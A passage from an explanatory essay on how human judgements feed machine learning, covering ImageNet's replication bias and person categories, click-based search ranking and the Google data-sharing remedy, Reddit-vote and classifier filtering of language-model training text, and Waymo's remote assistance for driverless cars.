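To control for difficulty, they had used selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image as showing a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and original ImageNet images were mixed into the same grids. The researchers built three test sets from the same candidates:

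| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had also checked the images by hand and removed wrong ones. The choice of how to use workers' votes therefore changed the scores by 14 points, about the same as the spread among all the later networks they tested. The first row is puzzling because the original images averaged 71%, so the matched images should have been slightly easier, yet models did far worse on them.

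Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would accept an image, and the same estimate means different things for images from different sources. Suppose that every image is either clear, so that 90% of people accept it, or doubtful, so that 60% do. Eight out of ten workers will accept a clear image 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time. Now take two collections:

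- In ImageNet, which workers have already filtered, 80% of the images are clear. An image with eight votes is then clear with probability 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 0.87. On average, 86% of people would accept such images.
- Among the raw candidates from Flickr, only 30% are clear. The same calculation gives 0.41, and only 72% of people would accept such images.

Both groups have a measured frequency of 80%, so the researchers would treat them as equally difficult. But many of the Flickr images reached 80% by chance, and a new group of workers would accept them less often.

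Using more workers per image reduces this bias but never removes it. Engstrom and colleagues derived a formula for a simple case in which the frequencies in each collection follow a smooth curve. With *n* workers per image, the new set behaves like a mixture in which a fraction *k*/(*n* + *k*) of the images are raw candidates and the rest are properly matched, where *k* depends on the curve for the raw candidates. In their illustration *k* is 4, so raw candidates make up 29% of the mixture with ten workers per image and 9% with forty.

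They then asked forty workers about each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. Both figures are well above the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and required a 95% approval rate. This shouldn't affect the comparison much, since workers saw both kinds of image together and couldn't tell them apart. The researchers also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' own data. When they chose images using five workers' votes, the remaining workers accepted those images 2 to 3 percentage points less often.

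The last step was to estimate how models would perform if the two sets were equally difficult. The gap in accuracy averaged 11.7 points across the models tested. Weighting the new images by their selection frequencies, as measured with forty workers, cut it to 5.7 points, and a statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

Nobody has fully explained those 3.6 points. One possible cause is that workers differ in how readily they accept any image, which the statistical model did not account for. Another is that two groups of workers, years apart, had accepted the original images, while only the second group had accepted the new ones. Models may also have been tuned to the old test to some extent. After the correction, each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Newer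 models still don't lose more accuracy on the new test than older ones, but it is no longer clear that they lose less.

Another suggestion is that the new photographs contain more objects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that about 48% of the new photographs have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of the originals. But the two figures come from different relabelling projects. An earlier study that relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen images found several valid labels for 34.4% of the new photographs and 30.0% of the originals, a difference too small to explain much.

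Recht and colleagues were right that the new images were harder and that models are very sensitive to this, but they wrongly assumed that matching the measured frequencies had made the two sets comparable.

### Categories for people

The 1,000 categories in the competition include only three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, which came from WordNet, as its other categories did. In 2009 the designers removed those labelled offensive in WordNet, but racial and sexual slurs remained.

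Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to these categories in 2019. Visitors to their website ImageNet Roulette could upload a photograph of themselves and see which category a model put them in. In their essay *Excavating AI*, they argued that sorting people by their appearance is never neutral.

ImageNet's maintainers reviewed its person categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). Twelve graduate students flagged any that were offensive, or that could offend if applied wrongly to someone, such as religions and sexual orientations. They flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 images. The researchers judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 could be recognised from a picture.

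Workers were also asked about categories they couldn't judge from an image, such as philanthropist. They had to pick out the images that showed one, though they couldn't see whether a stranger gives money away. The voting rule should have caught such cases, because workers who guess tend to disagree, but it failed when they shared a stereotype, such as an old man in a suit.

The maintainers planned to remove all 1,593 flagged categories and recommended that developers train only on the 158 categories. They also planned a tool to balance the remaining images by gender, skin colour and age. These measures deal with the slurs but only partly with Crawford and Paglen's objection. Yang and colleagues accepted that even an inoffensive label might be one that nobody should infer from a photograph.

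### What relabelling has found since 2025

The competition stopped testing classification in 2017, but researchers still use its validation set. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), top-1 accuracy on this set remains the most commonly reported result in visual recognition, and most researchers still use the labels from 2012. Many newer tests are also based on ImageNet's categories and images.

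Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators instead of using crowd workers. Before labelling, the annotators studied related classes together and rewrote unclear definitions. They could accept or ignore label suggestions generated by models.

They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the share Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label, compared with 21.6% in Tsipras and colleagues' sample and 14.9% in ReaL. Because the projects used the same photographs, the differences come from how each one asked the question.

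Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators for every object in the picture. The annotators zoomed in and found things like a sock on a distant visitor to a fountain, so the labels depended on how hard each person had looked. Partway through, the researchers had to change the question to ask only for objects that stand out at first sight.

The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91.4%. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts any of several labels. But on images whose only valid label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. The original test therefore made the lead of models that had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns look larger than it was.

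On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted its answer, at least in part, about half the time. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models working together produce better labels than either alone. They acknowledge that the models' answers may also have led annotators to repeat the models' mistakes.

Wrong labels are especially common in tests that researchers built to be difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that includes many from ImageNet, and estimates that 36% to 44% have a wrong label. Selecting images that models get wrong also selects images with wrong labels. Suppose that 6% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and that a model fails on half of those images but on only 5% of the rest. Then 3% of all images are failures with a wrong label and 4.7% are failures with a correct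 label, so 39% of the labels in a test built from the failures are wrong. This share rises as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the wrong labels stay the same.

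## Google Search and WebText: learning from clicks and votes made for other reasons

ImageNet's workers answered a question they were given. People who click a search result, or vote for a link on the discussion site Reddit, also make a judgement, but they do so for their own purposes and rarely think about who else might use it. Google uses clicks to rank pages, and OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose pages for training a language model.

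### What a results page records

The computer scientist Thorsten Joachims wanted to improve search engines without hiring experts to judge results, and users rarely replied when asked for feedback. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) instead used the search engine's log, which holds each query, the list of results in the order shown, and the links the person clicked. On his own search engine, every link led first to a server that recorded the click and then forwarded the person to the page.

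Google also records how long a user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly they click back from a page, according to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed the user. Mühlhoff calls such recording "tracking".

Clicks depend on the order of the list as well as on the pages. Hardly anyone scrolls to the 10,000th result, so it gets almost no clicks even if it is the best page. Joachims illustrates the problem with data from LASER, a search engine for computer science pages at Carnegie Mellon University. People had judged three of its ranking methods to differ substantially in quality, but over about 1,400 queries, the average position of a click was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 for the three methods, each uncertain by about one position. Users had clicked the most promising links they saw, whether or not any of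 them was good.

### Reading clicks as preferences

Joachims therefore treated a click as a comparison. In his example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they passed over result 2 before clicking on 3, and also 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on 7. The log then yields five preferences: 3 over 2, and 7 over each of 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields none because nothing ranked above it, and results 8 to 10 don't appear in any preference because the person may never have looked at them.

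To learn from these preferences, his program gives each page d a score for a query q. It describes the match between them by a list of numbers Φ(q, d), such as how well the query fits the page's title, and multiplies each number by a weight. It chooses the weights w to minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξ),

where each preference adds the condition

w · Φ(q, clicked page) ≥ w · Φ(q, skipped page) + 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

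The clicked page should score at least 1 higher than the skipped one, and ξ measures any shortfall. Some shortfall is unavoidable because people click carelessly and contradict one another. The constant C sets the balance between reducing these shortfalls and keeping the weights small. Small weights stop the program from fitting every chance click in the log.

Every preference that Joachims extracts favours a lower result over a higher one, so a program could satisfy them all by reversing the order of each results page. He added 50 further conditions for each clicked page, each requiring it to rank above a page chosen at random from the candidates. He explains that these conditions kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones. They did not come from users, but they are true most of the time.

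### Correcting for position

Later methods estimate how many people look at each position and adjust the clicks accordingly. They treat a click as two steps, looking at a result and then deciding to open it:

P(click) = P(looks at that position) × P(clicks, having looked).

Suppose everyone looks at the first result, one person in five looks at the fifth, and each result gets a click in 10% of searches. The first result is then relevant to 0.10 / 1 = 10% of the people who see it, and the fifth to 0.10 / 0.2 = 50%. A training program can correct for this difference in viewing by counting each click on the fifth result as five clicks.

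The engine still has to estimate how often people look at each position. It can do this by moving the same page between positions at random. If the page gets clicks in 30% of searches when it is first and in 6% when it is fifth, then people look at the fifth position a fifth as often as the first, since only the position has changed. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proposed an experiment of this kind in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). The drawback is that some users briefly get a worse list.

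The correction magnifies noise along with the signal. Over 1,000 searches, both results in the example would get about 100 clicks, and chance could easily shift either count by ten. That would move the estimate by one percentage point for the first result and by five for the fifth. At a position that only one person in 100 looks at, a single accidental click would count as a hundred, and no correction is possible for a page that nobody saw.

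Position can also change what people think of a result once they have seen it. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they searched, and secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of them. The students favoured the top result even when it was less relevant. They trusted Google's ranking, so some of their clicks reflected the ranking rather than their own judgement of the results.

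### Letting clicks decide between two rankings

A company that wants to know which of two rankings is better can avoid much of this by showing both at once. Interleaving mixes the two lists so that, however far down someone reads, they have seen almost equally many results from the top of each. The numbers may differ by one at most. All the links look the same, so the user can't tell which ranking supplied which. Joachims gives an example with two rankings, A and B:

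| Position in the mixed list | Result | In A's top four | In B's top four | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel Machines | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Support Vector Machine | no | yes | no |
| 3 | SVM-Light | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | An Introduction to Support Vector Machines | no | yes | no |
| 5 | Kernel methods references | yes | no | no |
| 6 | Mailing list archives | no | yes | no |
| 7 | Lucent demo applet | yes | no | yes |

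By position 7 the user has seen the top four results of both rankings. They clicked on three of A's and one of B's, so this search counts for A. One search proves little, but if A keeps winning over many searches, its top results are probably better. Interleaving only compares the two rankings, so it would produce a winner even if both were terrible. A page with a misleading title can also attract undeserved clicks.

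Joachims used this method to test his program. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used his search engine, which combined the results of five others, including Google. After training the program on 260 of their queries, he compared its results with Google's on 88 new ones. Users clicked on more of the program's results in 29 searches and on more of Google's in 13. The rest were ties or had no clicks. If users had no preference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

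This is an impressive result from 260 searches, but it is weaker evidence against Google than it seems. The program used Google's ranking as an input, and a place in Google's top ten was the second most important factor in a page's favour. The program also had an easier task, since it served one group of AI researchers and had learned to favour CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers. The calculation treats the 42 decided searches as independent, though only about 20 people made them.

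Searches without a click are becoming harder to interpret. They used to be a sign of poor results, but Google now often answers the question itself with an AI-written summary. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with such a summary and 15% of those without. Some people who didn't click had their answer and others gave up, but the log is the same for both.

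### How much the clicks are worth

The best public evidence on the value of click data comes from the US antitrust case against Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. One harm he identified was that rivals could not get enough users to learn from. More users produce more clicks, which help improve the results, and better results attract more users.

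The evidence covered Navboost, a part of Google's search system that stores which results people clicked for a query and uses those clicks to rank results for later users. Google trains it on 13 months of queries and clicks from all its users worldwide. Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to receive as much data, according to the court document that Search Engine Roundtable quotes.

Google argued that beyond a certain point, more clicks hardly improve the results. Statistically, this is right. Suppose Google receives a common query 16,000 times and Bing receives it 1,000 times, and 10% of people click on a particular result. Google's estimate of that rate is typically off by about a quarter of a percentage point, and Bing's by about one point. Both estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a result that 10% of people click on from one that 15% click on, so Google's extra data adds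 almost nothing for a common query.

The difference matters for rare queries. If Google receives a query 160 times and Bing receives it ten times, the typical errors are about 2.4 and 9.5 percentage points. Google can usually tell a 10% result from a 20% one, while Bing is close to guessing. Rare queries also account for most of the difference between the two companies' data. In an analysis cited in the 2024 ruling, 93% of 3.7 million different query phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. So a larger company can still benefit from receiving more kinds of query, even if additional data on each query brings diminishing returns.

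Google's own practice gives some support to both sides. It cut the data used to train Navboost from 18 months to 13, probably because the oldest clicks were no longer very valuable. But it still keeps more than a year of clicks. Mehta found that scale mattered without a clean measurement of how much of Google's lead over Bing comes from clicks, as opposed to its engineers or its much larger index of the web.

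### The order to share

As a remedy, Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to give competitors some of its search index and some of its user data, but refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome. The user data includes what Google uses to build Glue, a system similar to Navboost that covers other features of the results page, such as maps and videos. The order excludes data about advertisements.

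The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, explains who may receive the data. A competitor must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show every year that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. AI companies qualify because chatbots that draw on search results answer many of the same questions as a search engine. The opinion names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble requalifying. Recipients may use the data to improve their algorithms, but they may not sell it or pass it on without permission.

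The restrictions exist because searches can reveal highly sensitive information about individuals, which Mehta expected the data to contain even after privacy safeguards. Rivals most need data on rare queries, but these are also the most likely to identify the person who typed them, so strong anonymisation would tend to remove the data that rivals lack.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, worried that the court had cut the enforcers' proposals so far that the sharing might achieve little. Google thinks the order goes too far. In January 2026 it asked Mehta to postpone the sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once it had handed them over (Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026)). In May, Mehta refused for the time being. The sharing was still months away, so nobody could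 yet say what harm it would do. He told the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again (MLex, 2026).

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, Google urged the appeals court to reverse the finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google is also fighting a separate European order to share search data with competitors, which it says would expose people's private searches without sufficient anonymisation (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement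 To Share Search History Data*, 2026).

### WebText: pages that Reddit users had voted for

Search engines use clicks to rank pages for people. Developers of language models similarly have to decide which pages a model should learn from. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has billions of pages, but many are spam, menus or gibberish. Paying people to read them all would cost too much.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used Reddit votes as a cheap substitute for paying people to choose GPT-2's training text. They collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly the number of votes for a post minus the number against. A new post starts with one point from its own author, so a link needed a net gain of only two. This gave them 45 million links. After extracting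 the text, removing duplicates and leaving out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, they had just over eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they called WebText.

The threshold works like a weak form of redundancy, since at least two people besides the person who posted the link must have approved of it. It was meant only to exclude pages that nobody liked, so a page with three karma counted as much as one with 30,000.

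OpenAI took the votes as a sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. That may overstate what the votes show, because many voters hadn't opened the link. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded the browsing of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they cast 73% of their votes without first viewing the content. People who vote this way are judging the headline, but WebText contains the text of the linked page.

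Voters also influence one another, so there is less reason to count their votes as separate opinions. In an experiment on another news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments one vote in favour as soon as they appeared. These comments' final ratings were on average 25% higher than those of comments left alone (*Social Influence Bias*). With a threshold of three, one early vote could easily make the difference in whether a page is included.

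GPT-2, which was trained on WebText, still set new records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, without training on the texts those tests came from. It was also OpenAI's largest model at the time, so the records don't show how much the votes contributed. But a filter benefits the model if it lets through much less gibberish than Common Crawl contains, even when it excludes many good pages.

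### Filters that learn from earlier choices

WebText's eight million pages were too few for GPT-3, which was about a hundred times as large as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) went back to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to find pages that resembled those in WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its examples of poor text were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, some of which were good. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, based on which words the page contained.

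They did not set a fixed cut-off. The software drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. With the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page was (2 − s)⁻⁹:

| Classifier's score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

The randomness let in a few pages unlike anything in the approved collections. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on an expanded version of WebText, which made up about 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training.

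Votes on Reddit could now influence the selection of pages that nobody there had ever linked to, and any slant in the votes carried over to that selection. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a similar filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not correlate with whether news was factual. The classifier had learned what kind of writing its approved sources contained rather than how to judge quality.

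Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the choice of examples directly in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). They filtered the same web pages in different ways, trained otherwise identical models on the results, and compared the models on a fixed set of tests. The best classifier was trained on a set of instructions and answers largely written by GPT-4, and on popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of pages by this classifier's score raised average test performance by 3.5 percentage points compared with using a classifier trained on more conventional examples, such as Wikipedia and WebText-like pages.

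Reddit votes still mattered here, but they now came from people judging explanations, which is closer to what a developer wants than a vote for an amusing headline. DCLM also asked people to rate pages, and found that the filters that agreed best with those ratings did not reliably produce the best models. This casts doubt on the idea that better human judgement would be enough to choose good training data. People are much better at noticing whether a page is pleasant to read than at predicting what a model will learn from it.

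### FineWeb-Edu: a model gives the scores

The FineWeb-Edu dataset replaced votes with scores from a language model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face described it in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They used Meta's Llama 3 to rate nearly half a million web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with written instructions to add a point for each criterion a page met. The instructions focused on school-level material because otherwise the model favoured highly technical pages. Running a large model on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict Llama 3's scores and used it to rate the rest.

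Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A small model trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb text. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance rose from 8 to 12 percentage points. On ARC, a test of school science, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

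Developers can specify the quality they want, such as educational value, and change it later, which they couldn't do with Reddit's votes. But a single model now makes all the judgements, so its blind spots affect the entire collection, whereas voters differ from one another. The choice of test also matters, because a filter tuned to exam scores will discard text that doesn't raise them. A stricter cut-off improved results on exams of knowledge and reasoning but worsened them on two tests of everyday common sense.

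People still decide what the instructions ask for, where to set the cut-off and which tests to trust when comparing finished models, but they no longer judge individual pages.

Published recipes since then have combined these approaches. The Allen Institute for AI took about 95% of the text for the main training stage of OLMo 2, an open model from late 2024, from DCLM's filtered collection, so Reddit votes indirectly influenced the selection of nearly all that text. NVIDIA's researchers objected that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each discard about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for long training runs. They kept more good pages in their own collection, Nemotron-CC, by combining several classifiers, because many good pages scored highly on only some of them. The training data for OLMo 3, released in November 2025, repeats the highest-scoring pages several times. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic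 publish few details of how they filter text, so these open projects may not be typical of the strongest models.

### Payment for Reddit's data

OpenAI paid Reddit nothing for the votes it used to build WebText. By 2024 Reddit was selling access to its data. Google signed a licence reportedly worth $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed one that May. Before going public, Reddit told investors that the data contracts it had signed so far were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. The fees go to the company, not to the users who wrote the posts and cast the votes. The buyers mainly want the conversations themselves, especially new ones, whereas WebText used Reddit only to find pages on other websites.

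Reddit has also sued companies that it says took the data without a licence. In June 2025 it accused Anthropic of training on its users' posts, and said that Anthropic's software had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic claimed to have blocked the software. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit relied mainly on its terms of use and on unfair competition, not copyright, understandably, since its users own what they write.

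In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that collect data from the web. It alleged that the firms got around its barriers by copying Reddit posts from Google's results pages. As a trap, Reddit had published a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and it said the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

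## Waymo's remote assistance: a car that asks a person when it is unsure

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When the driving software can't interpret something with confidence, it can send a question to a remote worker, much as a program could call on Mechanical Turk. The car may need the person's judgement while it is waiting at a junction, whereas Reddit's users had voted long before anyone trained a model on the pages they liked.

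### One request, step by step

Waymo explained the process in a blog post, *Fleet response* (2024). Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, added details in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. One of the company's examples is a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern:

1. The software can't tell which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a request. It may do this as a precaution even when it could confidently drive on.
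2. The system passes the request to a free worker, whom Waymo calls an agent, with a certificate for that type of question. Agents don't watch any car between requests.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the video.
4. The agent indicates which lane is closed. In other cases they can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path.
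5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

The software steers and brakes the car throughout. According to McNamara, advice arrives on average in "a matter of seconds", and the software resolves most requests for advice itself before an agent answers.

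Some remote assistance tasks are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others go to a senior team in the United States. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### A question instead of a steering wheel

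A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. A remote driver abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 22 feet in that half second, and the driver's reaction time would add to the delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

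A half-second delay does little harm to an answer about the cones, because they will still be closing the same lane. The software uses the car's own sensors to handle whatever changes quickly, such as the cyclist. A narrow question takes an agent only seconds to answer, whereas a remote driver would have to watch the road continuously. Many questions have only a few possible answers, so supervisors can check the agents' answers. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and speed.

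Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour.

Because remote agents only advise the car, they can't simply take over when somebody needs it out of the way. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported.

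### When it is worth asking

A system should ask when its chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of asking:

p × C > c.

Suppose the software has a 2% chance of misreading the cones, a mistake would cause a loss of 50, and a request causes a loss of 0.5 through the agent's time and the passengers' delay. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is twice the loss from asking, so the software should ask. The two losses are equal at a 1% chance of error, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo treats the details of its system's limits as trade secrets.

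The simple rule assumes that the person is always right. If agents give a wrong answer with probability q, and the car follows it, the rule becomes

(p − q) × C > c.

If agents are wrong 0.5% of the time, asking saves 0.75, for a net gain of 0.5. At 1%, asking breaks even, and at 1.5% the car would do better on its own. Here, q should be the agents' error rate on the questions the software sends, which are likely to be harder than average for people too.

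### Active learning, and what it misses

Developers can apply the same idea to training. In active learning, they train a model on a few labelled items, run it on a large unlabelled collection, and have people label the items it is least sure of. They then retrain the model and repeat the process. If a dog classifier gives one photograph a probability of 0.99 and another 0.52, labelling the second will usually improve the classifier more.

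Choosing which examples a person labels can save a lot of work. For example, 1,000 photographs of animals might be arranged by snout length, with every animal beyond some unknown point being a dog. A person labels the middle photograph, which rules out half the possible positions of that point, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten labels are enough to find the exact point, whereas labelling photographs at random would typically take several hundred. Real photographs can't be ordered so neatly, and in this example one wrong label would send the search into the wrong half.

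Active learning fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives every wolf a 98% chance of being a dog, it won't select any wolves for labelling, and the mistake will persist through each round. Developers can reduce this risk by adding some randomly chosen photographs to those sent for labelling. If wolves make up 1% of the collection, 500 random photographs will include about five, and annotators who can tell wolves from dogs can label them correctly.

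The rule for asking has the same weakness, because p is the software's own estimate. If the software misreads a road sign with high confidence, the car won't send a request, so even a perfect agent can't help.

### Seventy agents and a school bus

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any one time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This is the number on shift, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave it as the company's total. About half of Waymo's agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo was then operating in six US cities. By August it was in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio may have changed.

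McNamara told Markey that software improvements had reduced the number of requests per mile, but he wouldn't give the number. He also withheld any record of incidents in which an agent's advice had played a part, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often agents are wrong.

One wrong answer is public because the NTSB investigated it. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, and its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt. These details come from the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed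 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Markey's office saw this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for this type of question. Software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. But it sent the question about the bus to an agent because it had not settled the matter itself, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer.

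The office also thought that a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might have been to blame. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. An extra tenth of a second of delay would also hardly matter for a question about a stationary bus.

A wrong "no" can endanger a child, while a wrong "yes" means a short wait. Waymo could therefore require two agents to answer "no" before the car moves. If each were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. However, a poor camera angle could mislead them both, and asking a second agent every such question would add to the agents' workload.

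### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune (2025)). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where every car halts and drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

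In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

More than 1,500 cars stopped for two minutes or longer, according to KQED. The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 stoppages, which could include the same car more than once. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a hearing in March that the cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

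A staff large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when many cars request help at once. If each question takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 questions an hour, almost three per car in the fleet. But if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits nearly 11 minutes, even if all 70 agents can take that type of question and no other city needs them.

Asking also became more disruptive. If a long wait in a junction raises the penalty for a request from 0.5 to 5, the break-even chance of error rises from 1% to 10%, and a car with a 2% chance of error should drive on. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

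Waymo's main change was to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This seems the right remedy, because hundreds of cars had been requesting help separately over the same event, but it doesn't help when a different unexpected event confuses a whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. An agent who deals with each car separately might not see which one has to move first.

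Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and now put urgent problems first, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless cars to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after the Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) attributed this to heavy traffic and said some cars had run out of power, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the changes to remote assistance worked.

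### Whether the cars are autonomous

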